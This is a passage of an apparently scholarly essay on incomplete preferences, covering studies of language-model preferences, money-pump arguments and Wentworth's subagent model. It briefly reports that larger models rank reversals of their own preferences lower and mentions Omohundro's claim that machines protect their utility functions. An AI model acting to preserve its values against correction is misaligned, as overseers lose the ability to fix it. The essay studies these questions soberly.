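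People also give different answers to the same moral question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one such choice, reproduced in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), both patients would gain 25 years of life. One has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and works 10 hours a week. The other has no dependents, has waited one year and works 30 hours. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult and took longer over it.

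Someone who doesn't rank two patients might well pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday, but so might someone with a slight preference who is sometimes distracted. In simulations, Keswani and colleagues modelled people who simplify their moral views while answering, people who add considerations and people who replace their views. A survey designed to learn someone's preferences quickly can do badly when those preferences change a great deal, because it relies on earlier answers. The answers alone also wouldn't show whether the person had thought of something new or had just become tired.

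### Language models that become more decisive

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

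More capable models gave more consistent answers, and cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ. The probability of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This predicted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

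Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that preferences become more complete. Their proxy for completeness was a model's average confidence, meaning how reliably it picked the same option across repetitions and both orders of the options. But an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and would score very low, while an agent with a gap between every pair could score very high if it had a fixed habit, such as always picking the option that comes first alphabetically. The proxy measures decisiveness, and they acknowledge that it does not by itself show whether the preferences are coherent or random.

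Other studies have measured completeness in ways even further from its usual meaning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. They defined completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the options on the menu, so a model that chose between "A" and "B" at random would score perfectly.

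Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models ranked a reversal lower when the original preference was stronger. The puzzle of the fixed utility function would lead us to expect this of an agent that judges by its present values, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the result does not show models resisting such changes. They did not test changes that fill a gap in a model's preferences without reversing any.

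### Whether a forced choice can reveal a gap

Some language models answer "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues also found that their utility model predicted choices better when they counted answering "A" in both orders as an even split between the options.

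This shows that the habit is not mere confusion, but it does not show indifference. An agent with a gap between the car and any sum from $2,000 to $8,000 would have given the same answers. Telling indifference from a gap would require offering $3,000 and then a slightly larger sum, such as $3,050. The fitted utilities can't settle the matter either, because a single utility function ranks all the options, without gaps, whatever answers it is fitted to.

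Even a small-improvement test is hard to interpret if choices are noisy. Suppose law and the clarinet each have an average utility of 5, and a pay rise lifts law to 5.25. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that law's share of choices will rise from 50% to only 57%. In 20 trials, that is one or two more choices for law, too few to distinguish from chance. If the standard deviation were 0.1, people would choose law 96% of the time.

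| The agent's attitude to A and B | Choices between A and B | Choices between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, without noise | Either | Always A+ |
| Indifferent, with much noise | About half each | A+ slightly more often |
| Gap that the improvement does not close | Any pattern | Any pattern |

The last row is the most awkward for experimenters. Maximality allows an agent with a gap to pick at random, always pick A, or choose based on something irrelevant, so no pattern of forced choices can rule out a gap. Repeated small improvements can make indifference unlikely, but experimenters also need to know what the agent does when it is allowed not to choose.

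In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested one of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries well above lives in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a scale with no neutral point, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint for every pair. This could reflect indifference, a gap in its preferences or training on how to answer such questions. Indifference is the natural reading for lives in different countries, and it is also the morally better attitude.

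In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. When models compared 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these answers for between 48.2% and 100% of pairs, which forced choices had hidden. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the values it ranked in the abstract and those it followed in forced moral dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could give these answers in the abstract comparisons. The preferences it still expressed were apparently the ones it acted on. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero.

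A model may answer "depends" because the question leaves out facts that would decide the matter, not because there is a gap in its preferences. The physician in Levi's example would give the same answer if asked whether to operate on a patient no one had described. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people whose choices supply training data often must choose between options they can't compare.

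### Small improvements and competing rankings

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to giving language models a small-improvement test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best in one respect, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. If a model has a coherent ranking, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the steps.

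Ajayi and colleagues treat a failure as a sign of incoherence, but some failures could be signs of gaps in a model's preferences. Suppose a model chooses A over B and then B over A+, although it prefers A+ to A. Its preferences are circular only if each choice expresses a preference. An agent that doesn't rank B against either A or A+ may pick A the first time and B the second without contradicting itself. The test can't identify which failures are of this kind. It also passes a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all, and one would expect many such unresponsive stretches from an agent that has a gap and chooses by a fixed habit.

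The models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom, and most coherent on the survival of people and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no clear rise in coherence with model size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored higher than the largest. Letting these models reason before answering helped more, raising the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. Rankings in the deliberative polls also became more orderly after discussion. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%, and it generally helped least on the subjects where models were least coherent.

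Contradictory answers might also come from several coherent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models forced choices about whom a runaway car should hit, which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Chawla and colleagues showed that a single ranking with random noise could not explain patterns like this, even allowing for wording and order. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model drew one ranking at random for each answer.

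This looks much like the set of utility functions that represents an agent with incomplete preferences. A model that draws a ranking and then picks its top option would satisfy Levi's rule, because every option it chose would come first on some ranking in the set. But Chawla and colleagues found several rankings on the factual questions too. One model's answers about city populations behaved like a mixture of nearly five rankings, although cities have only one true order of size. A mixture can therefore come from ignorance as well as from conflicting values. On the moral dilemmas, one of the newer models, Gemma 4 31B, showed a single ranking, while the human answers behaved like a mixture of between two and three rankings.

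Rankings also shift with the task. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences stayed stable under translation, typing errors and rewording, although *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models answer inconsistently when the same moral choice is phrased in several ways. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Across 1.2 million choices, the broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one good for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The career-chooser would show a similar pattern if she used a weight of 0.4 in one mood and 0.6 in another, since only her choice between law and the clarinet would change.

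It is not clear that these rankings guide what models do outside such tests. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promises preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models might have disbelieved the promise, or already been trying as hard as they do without urging. But the rankings could still mostly describe how models answer forced-choice questions.

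### Rankings that experimenters put there

Language models can also fill gaps in another person's stated preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some cases the ranking didn't settle the answer. Instead of saying so, all four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. The models mentioned in only a few responses that they were making an assumption. They applied this rule very consistently, but nothing the person had said supported it.

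In other experiments, the researchers chose the ranking themselves. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to have levels of risk aversion they had set in advance, and its later choices matched these levels closely. The model would have chosen between investments in an orderly way whether they had made it cautious or bold. Training can also aim to leave some options unranked, as in proposals about shutting down AI agents.

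Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model toward a moral and political target, the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six American citizens whose ages, jobs and incomes were drawn from census data. The small model became less politically biased, including on questions it had not seen in training. Mazeika and colleagues chose an assembly because they thought it a fair way to settle contested moral questions, but the training rewarded the small model only for matching the votes and did not require it to assess whether the method was fair.

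## The trader who can be led to something worse: the money-pump argument for completeness

Mazeika and colleagues gave their small model a ranking by training it. Some decision theorists think every agent with gaps in its preferences already has a reason to acquire a ranking. An agent without one could be led through a series of trades, none of which goes against its preferences, and end up with something worse than it started with. If this shows that gaps are irrational, a person would have a good reason to fill hers, though she might still not know which way to fill them.

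The first money pump, published in 1955, was about circular preferences. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a prospective professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes this threat as a common answer to why preferences should not be circular. The professor prefers the new contract at every swap, so the dean only has to make the offers. It is harder to exploit someone who merely has a gap in her preferences, because she can always refuse to swap.

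### An egg and a wedding album

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) illustrates a gap with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a trader owns the egg (A) and has no ranking between it and the album (B). Taking a dollar away from the egg would not settle the matter. But she prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar (A−), because the second is the same egg and leaves her a dollar poorer. Somebody who wants her dollar makes two offers, and tells her about both in advance:

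1. She may swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she may then swap the album for the egg and pay a dollar.

At the first offer she compares the album with the egg and prefers neither. At the second she compares the album with the egg minus a dollar and again prefers neither. Maximality therefore permits both swaps. If she makes both, she has paid a dollar to get back an egg she could have kept. Thornley credits this example to Ruth Chang's *Introduction*.

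Maximality also permits her to refuse either offer. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing", because rationality does not require her to accept every step. If she stops after the first swap, the other person has exchanged an album for an egg, perhaps without wanting to, so the pump is a poor way to make money. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) also argues that the cases people use to reveal gaps need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

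Broome's student made the same two moves when he stayed instead of taking the safe route, and then left by the dangerous one. But nobody had told him on Monday that the safe route would close. A money-pump argument requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, since losing out to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

### Which swap was the mistake

If the trader makes both swaps, Gustafsson thinks she acts irrationally when she gives up the egg. By the second offer, she can no longer have the egg without paying. She can only choose between the album and the egg less a dollar, and she prefers neither to the other. If she regrets either swap, it should be the first, because she gave up the egg, which she prefers to the egg less a dollar.

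He adds that the first swap was irrational even if she then stops and keeps the album, because the rationality of a choice may depend on what she expects to do later but not on what she actually does. He concludes that a rational trader follows a rule of precaution, by which she does not give up the egg for a choice between the egg less a dollar and something she does not prefer to the egg.

One objection is that the precaution seems pointless if she is certain she would keep the album, perhaps because she always breaks such deadlocks by keeping what she has. Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects. Her habit would matter only if it made the second swap irrational, and he denies that it could, because the habit does not change how the two remaining options compare.

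The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that neither swap need be irrational, even though making both is. Suppose the trader is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album first, then the egg, then the egg less a dollar. The other puts the album last. The first swap is right on the first ranking and the second swap is right on the second, but making both swaps is wrong on either ranking. Broome used the same structure to argue that the student definitely made a mistake on one day or the other. Gustafsson replies to Rabinowicz that a requirement that condemned only the whole sequence could not guide the trader at any moment, since she never chooses the whole sequence at once. This is a strong reply if requirements of rationality must guide each choice separately. Someone who thinks people can also plan rationally will ask why they can't follow a requirement on plans.

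### Four offers and a cautious trader

Precaution saves the trader from the first pump, because she refuses to give up the egg. Gustafsson then offers a second pump, the "Precaution Money Pump", which exploits her precaution. She again starts with the egg and knows all the offers in advance. The trading ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg less $1 (A−) | She hears the second offer |
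| Second | Egg less $2 (A−−) | She hears the third offer |
| Third | Album (B) | She hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Album less $1 (B−) | She keeps the egg (A) |

Her gap is wide enough that she does not rank the album against the egg, even if the egg comes with a loss of one or two dollars. She also does not rank the album less a dollar against the egg. She uses backward induction, which means predicting what she would do at the last offer and working back to the first:

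- At the fourth offer, she might take the album less a dollar or keep the egg, since she prefers neither.
- At the third, she can have the album. If she declines, she might end up with the album less a dollar, which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the album. Precaution tells her to take the album.
- At the second, declining therefore gets her the album, which she doesn't rank against the egg less two dollars. She might do either.
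- At the first, she can keep the egg by paying a dollar. If she declines, she might later pay two dollars for it, and the only other result is the album, which she does not prefer to the egg less a dollar. Precaution tells her to pay.

She pays a dollar to keep her own egg, although she could have kept it for nothing by declining every offer. Her preferences and her precaution require the payment, so this pump is forcing. Gustafsson adds that if her gap remains despite small differences in money, the exploiter can arrange many such rounds in a row and get her to pay a large sum at the start to be left alone.

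A trader who pays at the first offer never receives the later ones, so one might wonder why her reasoning should rely on what she would do if she did. If she could reach them only by choosing irrationally, she might no longer trust herself to choose well. Gustafsson avoids this problem by first supposing that she could reach all four offers without choosing irrationally, and showing that this leads to a contradiction. He then does the same for the first three offers and for the first two, which leaves only paying at the first offer.

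He lists ten assumptions behind the argument.

| Assumption | What it means for the trader |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational for her to pay for what she knew she could keep for free. |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would make her do this in some possible case are irrational, even if the case never arises. |
| Possibility of the pump | Somebody could face these four offers. |
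| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | When she has a gap, making one of the two things slightly worse can leave it open. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a small loss on the egg leaves the gap open, so does some small loss on the album. |
| Backward induction | She takes her own later choices into account, at least where she could arrive without an irrational choice. |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Options she can no longer reach make no difference to what it is rational to choose now. |
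| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Passing up the egg and then choosing the egg less a dollar is an irrational sequence. |
| Rational Decomposition | If a sequence is irrational and her beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in it is irrational. |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later. |

The last three, together with Decision-Tree Separability, support the rule of precaution. Someone who finds that rule obvious can accept it without the last three. Weak Insensitivity to Souring is a stipulation about what counts as a gap, much like the small-improvement test.

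The argument looks weakest at the third offer. The trader takes the album only to avoid ending up with the album less a dollar, but she could decline both the third and fourth offers and keep the egg, which she does not rank below the album. It is odd that she must give up the egg for an album she can't rank against it, just to prevent a mistake she could avoid by declining the fourth offer. Gustafsson would answer that taking the album less a dollar would not be a mistake by then, because she could no longer get the album without losing the dollar. His answer depends on Decision-Tree Separability, which his main critics reject.

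Gustafsson has since returned to the subject in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025). *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) cites both that paper and the book for the claim that incomplete preferences expose people to money pumps.

### Sticking to a plan

The trader could also decide at the start to keep the egg, and then decline every offer. Edward McClennen defended this approach, known as resolute choice, in which a person follows her plan even where she would have chosen differently without it. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them.

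In one version, adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she prefers the egg to the album. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up the gap in her preferences to escape exploitation, the gap still looks irrational. In another version, adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. But people can break their plans. Odysseus could not break his because he had his crew tie him to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens, and the four offers include no such option. If the exploiter added one, he could charge so much for it that she would not want it.

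She might instead follow the plan against her preference at the time. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences are meant to cover everything she cares about. If she has a second-order preference for being steadfast, he thinks her ordinary preferences should already take it into account.

A fifth version lets her care about how she got something. Having the egg but a dollar less would then be a worse outcome for her if she could have kept the egg for free. Gustafsson objects that the free egg is a sunk cost by the time she makes this comparison, so it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, since it restricts what people may rationally care about. The restriction is hard to accept in full, because a person who minds having let a swindler lead her in a circle does not seem irrational, even if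 minding won't recover her dollar.

The sixth version is the most useful to someone whose preferences have gaps. It tells her to follow her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, so it never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality *required* her to follow this rule, his argument for completeness would fail, because she would know that she would keep the egg at the fourth offer and could safely decline the third. But he sees no such requirement. At the start, she may have rejected the plan of ending up with the album less a dollar because it was worse than the plan of taking the album. Once the album is gone, that is no longer a reason to reject it.

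*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) also concludes that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but that rationality does not require people to be resolute. It suggests that rationality applies to individual actions, not to a series of them. The trader can therefore choose to be resolute and keep her dollar. This does not defeat Gustafsson's argument, which needs only the claim that taking the worse album at the fourth offer would not be irrational.

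### Refusing what is worse than something already turned down

Other philosophers and economists reject Decision-Tree Separability more directly. They defend history-dependent choice, in which a person lets the options she turned down earlier limit what she may choose now. Ruth Chang and the economist Michael Mandler both did so in 2005. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Mandler and Aumann among the theorists who argue that rationality does not require completeness.

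Thornley's version of the idea comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than other available ones. Many inferred that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none establishes this claim about agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro, one of the first to argue that machines would protect their utility functions, claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, but according to Thornley he overlooked completeness.

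This left the money-pump arguments, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms all rely on completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he had already argued that the usual money pump against intransitive preferences fails if rational people may have gaps in their preferences. He argued that it works if their preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, which is another way to understand someone torn between law and the clarinet. So his case for the other axioms depends on whether people can safely have gaps.

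Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. In the first money pump, a trader who follows this rule and has swapped the egg for the album will refuse to swap the album for the egg less a dollar, because that is worse than the egg she gave up. She keeps the album, which she does not consider worse than the egg, and pays nothing.

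He also argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backward from them. Suppose she has turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. This could go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to the remaining option, Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z. Everything she could still get would be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

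We can follow the rule through Gustafsson's four offers:

- At the fourth offer she has already turned down the album, so she refuses the album less a dollar and keeps the egg.
- At the third, she can therefore have the album now or the egg later. She may choose either.
- At the second, she has already turned down the egg less one dollar, so she refuses the egg less two.
- At the first, declining will get her the egg or the album.

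The rule alone doesn't stop her from paying a dollar at the first offer, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. But Gustafsson's precautionary reasoning now helps her. If she declines, nothing she might end up with is worse than the egg less a dollar, and the egg itself is better. So she should decline, and she then finishes with the egg or the album without paying.

The proof doesn't cover surprises. Suppose a musician turns down a law job at £40,000 to play the clarinet, and a year later her orchestra unexpectedly closes. She can now have a law job at £38,000 or no work at all. She prefers the job to no work, but both are worse than the job she turned down, so the rule as stated forbids both. Thornley does not think that losing out through ignorance shows a defect in someone's preferences. The sensible remedy is to drop the rule when circumstances change in a way she could not have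 foreseen, though she would then need a way to recognise such changes.

Gustafsson and Thornley also disagree less than it may seem, because Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires complete preferences, while Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have them. An agent that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing by it and is safe from these pumps, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences to protect itself. This can be true even if breaking the rule at the fourth offer would not be irrational at that moment.

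### Whether the rule fills the gap anyway

A trader who follows the rule might seem to have filled the gap in her preferences without admitting it. After trading the egg for the album, she always refuses to trade the album for the egg less a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album.

Her other choices can show that she still has a gap. She may swap the album back for the original egg, since the egg isn't worse than anything she has turned down, and she may later swap it for the album again. She could also do this if she were indifferent between them. But suppose somebody then offers her the egg plus a dollar for the album. If she were indifferent, she would have to accept. Under Thornley's rule she may still decline, and declining would show a gap by the small-improvement test.

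Declining limits her later choices, however. Once she has turned down the egg plus a dollar, she may no longer swap the album for the plain egg. In general, the rule settles her choice between two unranked things once she has turned down something she prefers to one of them. If this happened for every pair she doesn't rank, she would choose as though she ranked them all. Writers on AI call this kind of narrowing trammelling. How far it goes depends on which offers she gets and how many, and a trader who gets only a few may never come close to choosing that way.

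The suspicion is therefore partly right about behaviour, but less plausible about preferences. On Gustafsson's own account, a preference is a disposition to rank two things if one compares them. When the trader compares the album with the egg less a dollar, she still ranks neither above the other. She keeps the album because of what she gave up for it. Another trader with the same preferences, who started with the album and swapped it for the egg, would refuse the album less a dollar. The two traders refuse different things because they received their offers in a different order, and neither has discovered anything about the egg or the album.

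### Any ranking would do

Suppose Gustafsson is right after all and the trader should complete her preferences. She can't do it by treating options as equal whenever she hasn't ranked them. The egg and the egg less a dollar would then both be equal to the album, and so to each other, although she prefers the first. But many other completions are open to her, and all of them protect her from the four offers.

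| How she completes her preferences | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Egg better than album, even after losing $2 | Egg, with nothing paid |
| Egg and album equal | Egg or album, with nothing paid |
| Album better than egg, even after losing $1 | Album, with nothing paid |

Completions between these also work. Every completion keeps her existing preferences, so it ranks the egg above the egg less a dollar and the album above the album less a dollar. The best thing on offer is therefore always the egg or the album without a payment, and a trader with a complete and transitive ranking can get it by working back from the last offer.

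Other money pumps might rule out some completions. Elga and Gustafsson describe a patient choosing between a well-tested treatment that works half the time and two new ones, exactly one of which would cure her, though nobody knows which. Some people prefer the well-tested treatment to each of the new ones. Elga and Gustafsson argue that people who dislike unclear odds in this way can be led to accept a small penalty to avoid learning something, even if their preferences are complete. If this argument works, it limits how the trader may treat uncertainty but doesn't settle whether she should rank the egg or the album first.

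The same is true when the options differ morally. Suppose two hospitals each have one kidney and two patients they can't rank. At each hospital, one patient looks after three elderly relatives, and the other works longer hours. The first hospital decides that dependents come first, and the second decides that work does. If each builds its decision into a complete ranking, they are equally safe from exploitation. At most one can have discovered which patient has the stronger claim, and their safety is no evidence about which hospital did, if either.

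Gustafsson remarks that people who revise their preferences to avoid a money pump seem to have "learned the lesson" of these arguments. They may well have learned that gaps in their preferences can be costly. That gives the hospitals a reason to have some ranking of their patients, but it would have supported the opposite ranking just as well. If a hospital ranked its patients only to avoid exploitation, it could have made a mistake by leaving the gap open or by contradicting one of its other preferences, but by that standard it could not have been wrong about which patient to put first.

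The inference from exploitation to irrationality can also be disputed. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that it faces many objections, and that a full argument would have to show that the recommended preferences cannot be exploited too.

The threat of exploitation could still lead people to learn something if it made them look harder at the options. Members of the first hospital's committee might begin comparing the patients only because they feared looking inconsistent, but then notice that the three relatives have nobody else to care for them, and put the carer first for that reason. They would still have this reason if nobody could ever exploit the committee. If they would happily reverse the ranking once the danger had passed, they were probably only protecting themselves.

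## The agent made of bargaining parts: gaps filled by contract or by habit

The trader lost her dollar because maximality lets an agent make any swap it has no preference against. An agent could be more conservative and keep what it has unless it prefers something else. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent like this. It prefers whichever of pepperoni and mushroom pizza it already has, so it won't trade one for the other, and nobody can lead it through a circle of swaps.

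John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, models this agent as a committee of "subagents" that must agree unanimously to any change. For example, one subagent wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Neither objects to adding a second topping, but one of them always vetoes replacing one topping with the other. Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences don't go in a circle.

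The committee closely resembles the set of utility functions that represents an agent with preferential gaps, with one member for each function. The veto adds a rule for acting in a gap, which is to stay put, so where the agent ends up depends on where it started. Wentworth suspects that people's behaviour also comes from something like a committee of competing wants. If so, a lawyer might turn down every offer to play the clarinet without preferring law, since she would have been just as unwilling to leave the orchestra if she had started there.

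### A deal over pizza

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute retells the argument that changed Wentworth's mind. Suppose Alice and Bob can each veto two trades. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both, and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper richer. Soares expects people clever enough to see this to find a way to make the deal.

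Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, apply the idea to agents with gaps. Their example is about themselves. John and David have to share a pizza, and they score the toppings differently:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes. Together they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

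Whether both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on which swaps come up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they have a mushroom pizza tonight and can swap it for anchovy, and an 80% chance that they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David's expected score falls from 2.6 to 2.2, so he won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign the contract, a random draw decides whether each gives up his veto. Here John gives up his for certain, and David gives up his with some probability *q*.

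| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected score | John's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| *q* = 1/8 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| *q* = 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| *q* = 1/2 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| *q* = 1 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

At *q* = 1/4, the two swaps are equally likely, because 80% × 1/4 is 20%. Anchovy is as likely as it was without a contract, and the whole 20% chance of mushroom moves to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever their exact scores.

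Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works for any agent that prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of the other two. They call this pattern strong incompleteness, and the small-improvement test is designed to detect it. The agent adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves C as common as before. The agent then gets B in some cases where it would have got A.

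Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has a reason to remove them, by a contract among its parts, by binding itself in advance or by rewriting its preferences. Gaps can remain after the draw. If David keeps his veto, the two men rank anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but won't swap either of those two for the other. Wentworth and Lorell count this as maximising a utility function, since one could assign anchovy and pepperoni the same utility.

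The career-chooser's old preferences didn't favour either way of filling her gap. John and David's old preferences do favour their contract over having none, but this depends on the swaps they expect. If the chances were reversed, so that the swap from mushroom to anchovy came up 80% of the time, David would give up his veto for certain and John would give up his with a probability of 1/4. The two men would then usually rank pepperoni above anchovy and leave anchovy and mushroom unranked, although neither would feel differently about any topping.

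### When the parts gain nothing

A contract makes no difference to John and David if the swaps it covers never come up. If nobody will ever offer them pepperoni for anchovy, David loses nothing by his promise and John gains nothing from it. Wentworth replied in the comments on the post that they would then be indifferent between their old preferences and a completed version containing a preference they never use. That is much weaker than the original claim, because indifference gives them no reason to sign.

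One reader replaced the pizzas with John's and David's lives. Each man would rather be the one who survives, and some of the swaps a contract would need require bringing a dead man back to life. Other readers pointed out that making a contract takes resources, and that rational people with private information sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

Even a good contract can miss trades that both parties want. One reader supposed that offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni came three times as often as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, so that David gave up his veto with probability 1/3. If each offer came up once, in the right order, the two men would get from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth answered that the argument needs only some contract that improves on having none, and that a better one might exist.

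Elliott Thornley, who proposed that agents with gaps should refuse anything worse than what they have already turned down, made the more basic objection that John and David need a contract only because they veto swaps without looking ahead. He suggested that they follow the Caprice Rule. They would rule out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence ended in something that neither ranked lower and at least one ranked higher, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. If they knew that they could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, they would end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead of staying with mushroom, and would still have a gap between the two.

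If they couldn't look ahead, they would sometimes miss the pepperoni, but they wouldn't know it and so would be under no pressure to change. Contracts therefore matter mainly when something farsighted chooses preferences for a shortsighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mentioned this possibility themselves, suggesting that a designer, evolution or a training process could do the choosing.

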